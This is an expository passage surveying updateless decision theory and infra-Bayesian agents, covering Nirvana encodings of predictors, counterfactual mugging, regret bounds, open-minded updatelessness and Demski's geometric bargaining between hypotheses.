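In the example, λ is ½ in both environments. Because the agent would have said "tails" on tails, b is 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Saying "heads" is now worth 1 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, and saying "tails" is worth 0.5 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS. The agent says "tails", as it planned.

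To calculate b, the agent needs to know its utility function and what it would have done in the other branches, neither of which Bayes' rule requires. It can forget everything else about those branches. If the set has only one member, b adds the same amount to every option, so this update rule leads to the same choices as Bayes' rule. Kosoy and Appel proved that an agent that updates this way never disagrees with its later self about which policy is better.

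### Turning a predictor into a set of environments

Unlike an ordinary environment, which responds to the agent's actions, Omega responds to what the agent would do. Kosoy and Appel represent Omega as a set of ordinary environments, one for each policy Omega might have predicted. The prediction is fixed in each environment, and if the agent ever acts against it, the agent enters a state called Nirvana, which gives unlimited reward.

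In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, the payoffs are:

| Choice | Predicted one box | Predicted both boxes | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | $1,000,000 | unlimited | $1,000,000 |
| Both boxes | unlimited | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The worst case is always a correct prediction, so the agent takes one box. Without Nirvana, the worst case for one-boxing would be $0, because the predictor might have left the box empty, so the agent would take both boxes for a guaranteed $1,000.

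Kosoy at first regarded the unlimited reward for a wrong prediction as an ad hoc device, but no observation can contradict it, because a perfect predictor never makes the mistake that would trigger it. Kosoy and Appel later found a more natural version, in which a wrong prediction leads to an empty set of possibilities. The minimum over an empty set is infinite by convention, so the calculation comes out the same. The theory also requires that, for every policy, some environment in the set avoids Nirvana, so the agent never has a reason to pursue it.

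The device requires policies that don't randomise. An agent that tossed a coin to choose between one box and two would have some chance of contradicting any prediction, so even its worst-case expected payoff would be unlimited. Kosoy and Appel treat dice and coins as part of the environment, which also covers cases where the dice are biased or someone else can read them.

This encoding avoids the logical counterfactuals that Dai's subroutine M had to supply, because the agent only calculates how well each policy would do in each environment.

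### Counterfactual mugging

In counterfactual mugging, Omega may have predicted that the agent would pay on tails or that it would refuse. Before the toss, the policies are worth:

| Policy on tails | Predicted to pay | Predicted to refuse | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $45 | unlimited | $45 |
| Refuse | unlimited | $0 | $0 |

Suppose the coin lands tails and the agent updates. In the environment where Omega predicted payment, λ is ½ and b is ½ × $100 = $50. Paying is worth $50 − $5 = $45, and refusing leads to Nirvana. In the other environment, b is $0, so refusing is worth $0 and paying leads to Nirvana. The worst case is still $45 for paying and $0 for refusing, so the agent pays. If it had dropped b, it would have compared −$10 with $0 and refused.

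The agent also refuses to pay in XOR blackmail, where its worst cases match the losses in the updateless calculation.

### Predictions that the agent can never test

The method can fail when a wrong prediction keeps the agent out of the situation where it could prove that prediction wrong. An example is the transparent Newcomb problem with a perfect predictor, who fills the second box if and only if she predicts that the agent will leave the $1,000 when it sees that box full.

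Suppose the agent plans to leave the $1,000 if the box is full and take it if the box is empty. In one environment, the predictor wrongly expects it to take everything, so she leaves the box empty. The agent never sees a full box, so it never contradicts her prediction and never reaches Nirvana. It gets $1,000, which is also the worst case for an agent that always takes both boxes. The two policies tie, so the agent has no reason to choose the one that UDT recommends. The same problem arises in Parfit's hitchhiker if the driver is a perfect predictor, because an agent left in the desert never gets the chance to pay.

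Kosoy and Appel rule out such cases with a condition they call pseudocausality, which requires that what happens to the agent not depend on what it would do in a situation with probability zero. The condition allows perfect predictors when the agent accepts a loss to make a bad situation impossible, but they cause trouble when the agent has to accept a loss in a good situation to make that situation possible.

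The result depends on which case the prediction is about, even when the boxes are the same. Suppose the predictor instead leaves the second box empty if and only if she expects the agent to take the $1,000 on seeing it empty. An agent that would refuse the $1,000 in that case can't be shown an empty box, because refusing would contradict her prediction and the agent would reach Nirvana. The agent therefore finds the box full and can take both boxes, for $1,001,000.

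In the original version, the agent again gives the updateless answer if the predictor has a small chance of error. If the predictor is 99% reliable, an agent she has misjudged still has a 1% chance of seeing the full box. One per cent of an unlimited reward is unlimited, so in the worst case the predictor again assesses the agent's policy correctly. The agent therefore leaves the $1,000, as UDT recommends.

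If the predictor makes no errors, the designer can instead make the agent explore by having it occasionally do the opposite of what it intended. The predictor must then predict the intention before anyone knows whether the action will be reversed. Kosoy and Appel also found a way to assign infinitely small probabilities to impossible situations, but this complicates the mathematics. In the AXRP interview, Kosoy described both repairs as a little hacky and suggested that pseudocausality might be an acceptable definition of a fair problem.

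### Learning from repeated play

The examples so far assume that the agent starts with the right hypothesis. Kosoy claims that if an agent instead learns by facing the same pseudocausal problem repeatedly, and its prior includes the relevant hypothesis, its payoff converges to that of the best updateless policy. Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* describes repeated versions of Newcomb's problem, XOR blackmail and counterfactual mugging, and states a theorem relating the best policy for the encoded problem to the best policy for the original.

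A predictor also cannot look arbitrarily far ahead, because changes to the agent's policy in the distant future must have little effect now. This allows an Omega that fills the box if it expects the agent to one-box for the next 100 rounds, but not one that requires the agent to one-box forever.

To measure how fast an agent learns, researchers use regret, which is the gap between a benchmark and the reward the agent expects to earn. Here the benchmark is what an agent could guarantee if it knew the true hypothesis but not which member of the set it would face:

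```
V*      = the highest worst-case reward per round under the true hypothesis
regret  = T · V* − expected total reward over T rounds
```

Suppose the true hypothesis guarantees an average reward of at least 0.3 per round for one action and 0.4 for another. Then V* is 0.4, and an agent that earns 380 over 1,000 rounds has a regret of 20, because it earned 20 less than the guaranteed 400. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, the average shortfall per round shrinks to zero.

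Regret is usually measured against the best policy in hindsight, but Appel and Kosoy (2025) point out in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that regret can then grow exponentially with episode length. An agent that does well against the worst-case benchmark will still benefit from a more favorable environment, because its reward approaches the best guarantee of any true hypothesis it considers.

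### The bounds, and which algorithms are fast

The first bounds covered bandits, in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action and sees an outcome. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) assigned each action a fixed but unknown set of distributions. The environment can pick any distribution from the set in each round, and its choices may be adversarial. If suitable linear equations define the sets, regret over T rounds grows roughly as √T, so 100 times as many rounds lead to only about 10 times as much regret.

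The bound depends on the geometry of the hypotheses and on the square of Z, the number of dimensions needed to describe them, but not on the number of actions or outcomes. Appel and Kosoy reduced Z² to Z. They also proved a √T bound for tasks made up of episodes with a finite number of states and actions, where the environment chooses from a set of distributions at each step.

Their method estimates the true hypothesis with a prediction market, as a logical inductor does for mathematical sentences. Each hypothesis has a bettor who profits if the hypothesis is true and the market's forecasts don't fit it. The market sets its forecasts so that the bettors' total wealth never changes, which means that nobody can keep profiting. With 1,000 hypotheses, there is a 99% chance that the market's total error stays below about 12, however many rounds the agent plays. (The error in a single round is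 at most 1.)

Another bettor corrects overly optimistic forecasts. Suppose a true hypothesis guarantees at least 0.7 for an action that actually yields 0.8, while the market predicts 0.9. The forecast is consistent with the hypothesis but too high. This bettor profits from such forecasts, which forces the market to lower them.

Neither paper shows that an agent could do these calculations quickly. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives an algorithm that runs in polynomial time and has a regret of roughly √T, which is close to the best possible. The algorithm requires the sets of actions and outcomes to be balls, the reward to be linear, and each hypothesis to consist of linear equations linking the action to the average outcome. The set of solutions to those equations must also not be tangent, or nearly tangent, to the outcome ball.

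The algorithm keeps a region of plausible action-outcome pairs. It chooses an action by its worst-case reward, with a penalty on outcomes outside the region, and repeats the action until the average outcome is too far outside the region. It then stretches the region to include that average and chooses again. The number of stretches grows only with the logarithm of T, and each run of repeated actions adds about √T to the regret. Kosoy and Pathak had proved a weaker bound of T^(2/3), which the AI model GPT-6 Astra improved to √T, working from their notes.

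Small changes make the problem NP-hard. Replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the set of all probability distributions over a finite list of outcomes, makes it hard even to find the best action for a known hypothesis. In another of Appel and Kosoy's examples, that step is easy but learning is still hard. They left open whether any polynomial-time algorithm achieves √T regret on the episodic tasks.

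These bounds apply to bandits and episodic tasks and don't specifically address problems with predictors. Repeated counterfactual mugging fits Appel and Kosoy's general framework if each "action" is a whole policy for one round. But an agent that chooses its policy before every toss doesn't need Nirvana or the special update, because simpler learners that choose this way also learn to pay.

### The first program

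In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) published what they describe as the first proof-of-concept implementation, with code. Their agent handles problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. It stores only the corner points of each set, which are enough to find the worst case, and applies the update with λ and b. When the set contained only one distribution, the agent's choices exactly matched those of an ordinary Bayesian agent.

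In the version of Newcomb's problem used to test the agent, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. One-boxing is better if the predictor is more than 55% accurate, and the agent switched to one-boxing at that point. But the programmers had given it the full table of payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. The program also lets the outcome depend directly on the policy, as the `world` function does in the ten-line UDT1.1 program.

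A second experiment tested learning. Two actions pay 1 with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, but the agent doesn't know which is which. In risky worlds, the action more likely to pay also has a chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't assign a probability to being in a risky world. The Bayesian agents in the table start with such a probability and always take the action that looks best.

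| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

Regret here means how far an agent falls short of the best policy for someone who knows the true world. The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian agent with a badly wrong prior, but no better than one with a correct prior. In mostly safe worlds, its regret was about 100 times the Bayesian agent's, and equal to choosing the poorer action 99 times. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their regret bounds are still linear, so these bounds don't show that average regret shrinks, as the √T bounds do.

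### How far the answers match UDT

If a programmer supplies one fully specified, pseudocausal problem, the infra-Bayesian agent chooses the same policy as UDT1.1. This supports Kosoy's claim for Newcomb's problem, XOR blackmail, counterfactual mugging and the noisy version of the transparent boxes. The claim fails for the transparent boxes with a perfect predictor unless the designer adds one of the repairs.

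Infra-Bayesian agents need an extension to deal with logical coins. Kosoy proposes giving the agent a computer that it treats as part of its environment, so that it can learn about the results of calculations as it learns about anything else. In the AXRP interview, Kosoy expected this to handle counterfactual mugging with a logical coin, but described the idea only in outline.

The two theories also differ when the agent has no probabilities for which problem it faces. Suppose it may meet either Omega or No-mega, who pays $100 to people who would refuse Omega. A policy of paying Omega is worth $45 if the agent meets Omega and $0 if it meets No-mega, while a policy of refusing is worth $0 and $100 respectively. Both policies have a worst case of $0, so the infra-Bayesian agent is indifferent. A UDT agent uses its prior probability of meeting No-mega to choose between them. The infra-Bayesian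 agent would do the same if its designer listed the two cases as separate hypotheses and gave each a weight.

One objection is that an agent that always plans for the worst will be too cautious. In another experiment by Aryal and colleagues, the agent knows only that one action pays off with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and another with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities can change every round. The agent always takes the second action, even if the first has paid more every time so far. Aryal and colleagues defend this by arguing that an adversary could be making the first action look attractive to exploit the agent later.

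The theory's more general reply is that the agent assumes the worst only within a hypothesis and can learn which hypotheses are true. If its list also included "the first action pays at least 0.6 on average", an agent with low regret would come to earn about 0.6 per round or more whenever that hypothesis was true. To find out, it would have to try the first action, which could be very harmful in a world with traps. If the designer leaves that hypothesis off the list, the agent will stay with the second action however often the first one pays.

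## Which beliefs the agent should start from

An updateless agent with an ordinary prior depends on its starting beliefs even more than an infra-Bayesian agent depends on its list of hypotheses. Cole Wyeth argues in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (2025) that such an agent could follow a bad strategy forever.

A poor prior is often a temporary problem for agents that update, since reasonable priors tend to lead to similar beliefs after enough evidence. An updateless agent cannot rely on this, and it is unclear how early its prior should be. Wyeth talked to many updateless decision theorists for a week and found no agreement. On the strictest view, the prior should date from before the agent existed, because someone may have studied its code when deciding whether to build it. The agent would then judge its policies using only what it could know about the universe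 by pure reason. On a milder view, the prior dates from shortly after the agent's creation. But then the agent could simply make binding commitments at that moment, unless it lacked the computing power to think of every useful one at once.

Wyeth's objection is strongest for beliefs about mathematics. Suppose Omega asks the agent for $10 if a conjecture is false, and pays it $100 if the conjecture is true and the agent would have paid if it were false. If the agent's early beliefs gave the conjecture a 90% chance of being true, the agent would keep paying long after disproving it.

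Martín Soto raises a related worry in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024). An agent that lets its actions depend on a fact can respond better in some situations, but an opponent can exploit that dependence in others. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied in the comments that an updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant, because it can learn anything and then respond as its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed but answered that the past self has to decide which actions may depend on which facts, and that no rule for deciding this works for every set of beliefs the past self might have. The prior can include the possibility that it is missing a lot, but Soto says in *Is it possible for all possible priors to converge on optimal behavior* that it has to end somewhere.

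One commenter proposed an agent that updates on its calculations and stays updateless only about observations, as Demski had suggested in 2019. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking, but it refuses to pay when Omega uses a digit of π instead of a coin flip, a drawback the commenter accepted. Soto objected that other agents might choose differently and try to gain an advantage by committing before they had calculated anything.

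In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), Dai was also unsure whether UDT was on the right track and listed seven unsolved problems, including how to be updateless about logic. In the discussion, Dai added that choosing a prior arbitrarily for Kosoy's infra-Bayesian agents would be "pretty unsatisfying". Kosoy replied that priors are subjective, and expected theory to narrow the choice, at best, to a class of priors that differ from each other by at most a constant factor.

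For an updateless agent, however, a constant-factor difference between priors can change the decision. A prior that gives No-mega a 20% chance and one that gives it a 40% chance differ by at most a factor of two, but an agent with the first prior pays Omega and an agent with the second refuses, whatever either agent later observes.

### Counterfactual mugging with evidence

Demski and colleagues agree that a logical inductor's early beliefs make a terrible prior, but they use a variant of counterfactual mugging to show that an updateless agent does not have to ignore evidence. In this variant, the coin is biased, and the agent considers every possible bias equally likely. Omega tosses the coin several times while the agent watches, then tosses it again to decide the outcome.

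In Version A, if the last toss lands heads, Omega considers what the agent would have done on tails after seeing the same demonstration flips. Let t be the probability of tails given those flips. Refusing is worth nothing, and a policy of paying after those flips is worth:

```
t × (−$10) + (1 − t) × $100  =  $100 − $110t
```

This is positive when t is below 10/11, or about 91%. If k of the n demonstration flips landed tails, t is (k + 1)/(n + 2). After eight tails in a row, t is 90% and the agent pays. After nine it is exactly 10/11, so the agent is indifferent, and after ten it refuses. If exactly one flip landed heads, the agent refuses only if there were at least 21 flips in total. The agent never updates its prior, but its best policy depends on how the demonstration flips landed, and it makes the same choices as someone who had estimated the bias before agreeing to the game.

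In Version B, Omega averages over all the flips the agent might have seen. On heads, Omega pays $100 with a probability equal to the agent's overall chance of paying. If a sequence of flips has prior probability w, being willing to pay after it adds ½ × w × $100 = $50w to the expected payoff and costs at most $10w. The agent therefore pays after any sequence, even a thousand tails in a row.

Demski and colleagues describe this agent as treating the last toss as fair. This description is exactly right only if Omega weights each sequence by its probability given that the last toss lands tails. If Omega used the overall probabilities and asked for $60, the agent would do better to refuse whenever t was above 5/6. The example shows that how much an updateless agent uses evidence depends on how the predictor uses it.

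The agent still depends on its prior to know which version it is playing. If it started out wrongly certain that it was playing Version B, it would pay after a thousand tails in Version A too. The example also provides the flips as a ready-made list of observations, which an agent that learns by calculating doesn't have.

Demski gives a less tidy case in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024). Suppose the agent's prior gives a 50% chance to Lizard World, whose inhabitants reward agents for having an updateful policy. If the reward is worth $200, a policy of paying Omega on Earth gains ½ × $45 = $22.50 and loses ½ × $200 = $100. The agent therefore refuses to pay Omega, even though it can see that it is on Earth. The standard analysis of counterfactual mugging assumes that the prior contains no such world. But an agent needs a broad prior to learn, and a broad prior will probably contain one.

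### Making commitments from current knowledge

Wyeth suggests an agent that updates on everything it knows and then uses EDT to choose commitments for the future. LessWrong users usually call this Son of EDT. If the agent hears of the game before the coin toss, it commits to paying Omega. If it hears only afterwards, it refuses to pay unless an earlier, more general commitment covers the case. Wyeth thinks it is reasonable to ask only that an agent do well on problems it anticipated.

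A programmer would have to write a list of possible commitments, a way to estimate what follows from each, and a mechanism that enforces them. The estimates could be ordinary conditional probabilities, though these are undefined for commitments that the agent is certain it won't make. The programmer would also have to decide when the agent may start making commitments. Wyeth concedes that an agent allowed to modify itself from its first moment would know as little as the early self that a UDT agent obeys, and that nobody should let a new agent modify itself without being able to undo the changes and restart it.

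Each commitment can draw on all the mathematics the agent has learned by then, which is an advantage over UDT. But EDT does not tile, so the agent might go through a series of odd self-modifications and end up with a policy that nobody understands. Wyeth calls the scheme "highly heuristic and ramshackle", though perhaps not as bad as it seems. It is closer to a description of what a sensible agent might do than to a decision theory that someone could check.

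### Revising the prior

Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness*, consider agents that are unaware of some possibilities. When an open-minded agent becomes aware of a new possibility, it works out the prior it should have had if it had been aware of that possibility from the beginning. It then follows the policy that is best under that prior, as far as its past actions allow. It doesn't condition the new prior on what it has observed, so it remains updateless.

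In one example, Alice plays Chicken against a driver who predicts her perfectly. If he expects her to swerve when he drives straight at her, he drives straight, and she swerves and loses 1. If he expects her never to swerve, he swerves himself and she loses nothing. Alice therefore plans never to swerve. He keeps coming anyway, and it occurs to her for the first time that he might be crazy and drive straight whatever she does, in which case they will crash and she will lose 10 unless she swerves.

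Let p be the probability she now thinks she should have assigned, at the start, to the driver being crazy. Never swerving is worth −10p and swerving is worth −1, so she swerves if p is above 1/10. If she thinks she should have considered the two kinds of driver equally likely, p is 1/2 and never swerving is worth −5, so she swerves.

An ordinary driver who foresees this can drive straight to make Alice think of the crazy driver and swerve. Macé and colleagues also define a version that keeps the old plan whenever revising it would allow such exploitation, but that version crashes into every crazy driver, and they prefer the exploitable version. Reserving some probability from the start for "something I haven't thought of" might help, but a reply under *Open-minded updatelessness* points out that Alice must still decide what to do once she thinks of the specific possibility.

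To build this agent, a programmer would need a function that takes any list of hypotheses and returns a prior. Macé and colleagues treat that function as an input. One popular rule is to keep the ratios between the probabilities of the old hypotheses when a new one is added, but this doesn't determine how probable the new one should be. Critics also argue that discovering a new possibility can be evidence about the old ones. The program would also need a way to notice new hypotheses.

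*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* supports the idea with a counterfactual mugging that repeats every week without end. Each week Omega asks for another $10 because of the same coin toss. If the toss had gone the other way, Omega would have paid $100 every week. A UDT agent keeps paying forever, since the calculation is the same each time. Demski suspects that many people who would pay in the first week would feel foolish by the hundredth.

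One remedy is to update on observations after a delay. At time t, the agent uses its prior updated on its first f(t) observations, where f grows without limit. Suppose the agent makes one observation a week and stays ten observations behind. If Omega asks for payment every week over the same coin toss, the agent pays for about ten weeks and then stops. If Omega used a new coin each week, the agent could go on paying, because it would not yet have updated on the latest toss. The agent would also eventually update on the fact that it isn't in Lizard World.

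The programmer has to choose f, much as in policy selection. An agent with a delay also has some reason to rewrite itself to be more updateless. Demski replies that an updateless agent with a broad, ignorant prior would probably want to rewrite itself too. He does not claim that rationality requires the delay.

### Bargaining between hypotheses

In *Geometric UDT* (2025), Demski considers a machine that has to find out whether people value puppies or rainbows. Each has a 50% chance, and the machine can tell which within three seconds. Filling the world with puppies is worth 90 if people value puppies, and filling it with rainbows is worth 100 if they value rainbows. If people care only about their own world, the best policy is to find out what they want and make it, which is worth 95 on average.

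The result changes if people also care about what the machine would have made in the world where they had the other values. Demski calls such values "nosy neighbours", a term from Diffractor.

| Policy | If people value puppies | If people value rainbows | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 180 | 0 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 0 | 200 | 100 |
| Make what people value | 90 | 100 | 95 |

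UDT now makes rainbows even after it has seen that people want puppies. Demski's alternative treats the two hypotheses like parties to a negotiation. If they can't agree, the machine falls back on an updateful policy, here making what people value. Otherwise, it chooses the policy π that maximises the product of the gains over that fallback:

```
Π_h  ( E_h(u | π) − E_h(u | fallback) )
```

Here E_h is the expected value under hypothesis h. Always making rainbows is ruled out because it would lower the expected value under the puppy hypothesis by 90. No other policy raises the expected value under both hypotheses, so the machine makes what people value. Suppose instead that each product were twice as easy to make in the other world. Making puppies in the rainbow world and rainbows in the puppy world would then have an expected value of 180 under one hypothesis and 200 under the other, and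 the machine would do that.

The policy that bargaining produces is also the best policy under some prior, so bargaining is in effect a way of choosing a prior. Demski calls this the "fair" prior, as opposed to the "honest" prior, which expresses what the agent believes.

A commenter objected that if people really care equally about both worlds, the machine should make rainbows everywhere, because they are easier to make. Demski answered that the 50% expresses ignorance about people's true values, and that bargaining is better by those values, whatever they are. Bargaining never does worse than the updateful fallback, but if people do value rainbows, always making rainbows is worth 100 more than bargaining.

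A programmer would have to divide the prior into hypotheses, and in counterfactual mugging this division determines whether the agent pays. If heads and tails are separate hypotheses, paying loses $10 under tails and gains nothing there, so the agent refuses. If one hypothesis covers both results, paying gains $45 on average, so the agent pays. With a single hypothesis for everything, the method is the same as UDT.

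Lizard World is also a problem for the bargain. If it is a separate hypothesis, the updateful fallback already earns the lizards' full reward. Paying Omega on Earth would forfeit that reward, so the bargain rules out paying, however improbable Lizard World is. UDT would at least ignore the lizards if they were improbable enough.

In an earlier sketch of the idea, Demski used a different fallback, in which both branches end up with nothing. Suppose the agent has $50 and Omega asks for $10 up to five times, each time based on the same coin toss. If the agent pays twice, it has $30 on tails and $250 on heads. The product of these amounts is 7,500, higher than for any other number of payments, so the agent pays twice and then stops. Demski's own example uses larger sums and gives the same result.

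Another problem with the formula is that two losses multiplied together give a positive number, so the program must explicitly exclude policies that make any hypothesis worse off. A further problem arises if one hypothesis values exactly the opposite of another. Anything that helps one then hurts the other, so every policy that isn't excluded scores zero, however much it helps the remaining hypotheses. Demski expects machine learning to produce many such pairs, and suggests bargaining only within a coalition of hypotheses that very probably includes people's real values.

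### Advising an agent and designing one

In February 2026, Demski returned to the case for updatelessness in *coherent care*, which distinguishes advising an agent from designing one. An adviser takes the agent's beliefs and options at one moment as given and recommends an action. A designer writes a procedure that maps any beliefs and options to an action, and judges it by its average result in the whole problem, including any predictions of what the agent would do. In the transparent Newcomb problem, an adviser can therefore recommend taking both boxes when both are full, as CDT and EDT do, while a designer prefers a procedure that leaves the $1,000 behind.

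Some philosophers conclude that the two sides are answering different questions. Demski disagrees, because a problem can look coherent to an adviser even though no agent of the kind in question could face it. In the smoking lesion problem, the agent believes that smokers are more likely to have the lesion. But an agent that knows it follows CDT expects to smoke whether or not it has the lesion, so its own smoking is no evidence that it has the lesion. If a designer puts a CDT agent into the problem, the beliefs the problem assigns to the agent don't match what happens. Demski calls a problem calibrated for a procedure if the beliefs it assigns to an agent using that procedure do match what happens, and thinks it is usually unfair to criticise a procedure for its results in a problem that isn't calibrated for it.

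Calibration can be defined more or less strictly. A looser definition lets Omega ask what the agent would do on seeing a full box that doesn't exist. A stricter one requires an agent that seems to see a full box to have accurate beliefs about whether it is real or part of Omega's prediction. The stricter definition favours updateful agents, because they then have the information they need to choose well. Demski prefers the looser one because it seems to cover more problems, and on that definition UDT gives the best procedure for each problem.

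Updateless decision theory does not give one procedure that is best for every problem. Suppose Omega uses a fair coin in one problem and a coin that lands tails 95% of the time in another. After seeing tails, the agent may believe the same thing in both problems, that the coin landed tails and Omega wants $10. A policy of paying is worth $45 with the fair coin, but 0.05 × $100 − 0.95 × $10 = −$4.50 with the other. A procedure that receives only the updated beliefs must give the same answer in both problems, so it is wrong in one. To do better, it needs the prior, which the problem does not supply. CDT and EDT need no prior, but they are the best procedures for fewer problems.

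Demski considers this a small drawback for agents such as AIXI that come with a prior. The drawback is larger if an agent's concepts change between decisions, because its old prior may assign no probability to things it has since learned to think about. One possible solution is to give the procedure a prior along with its current beliefs each time it runs. The prior could then change with the agent's concepts, as in open-minded updatelessness, but the designer would still need a rule for changing it.
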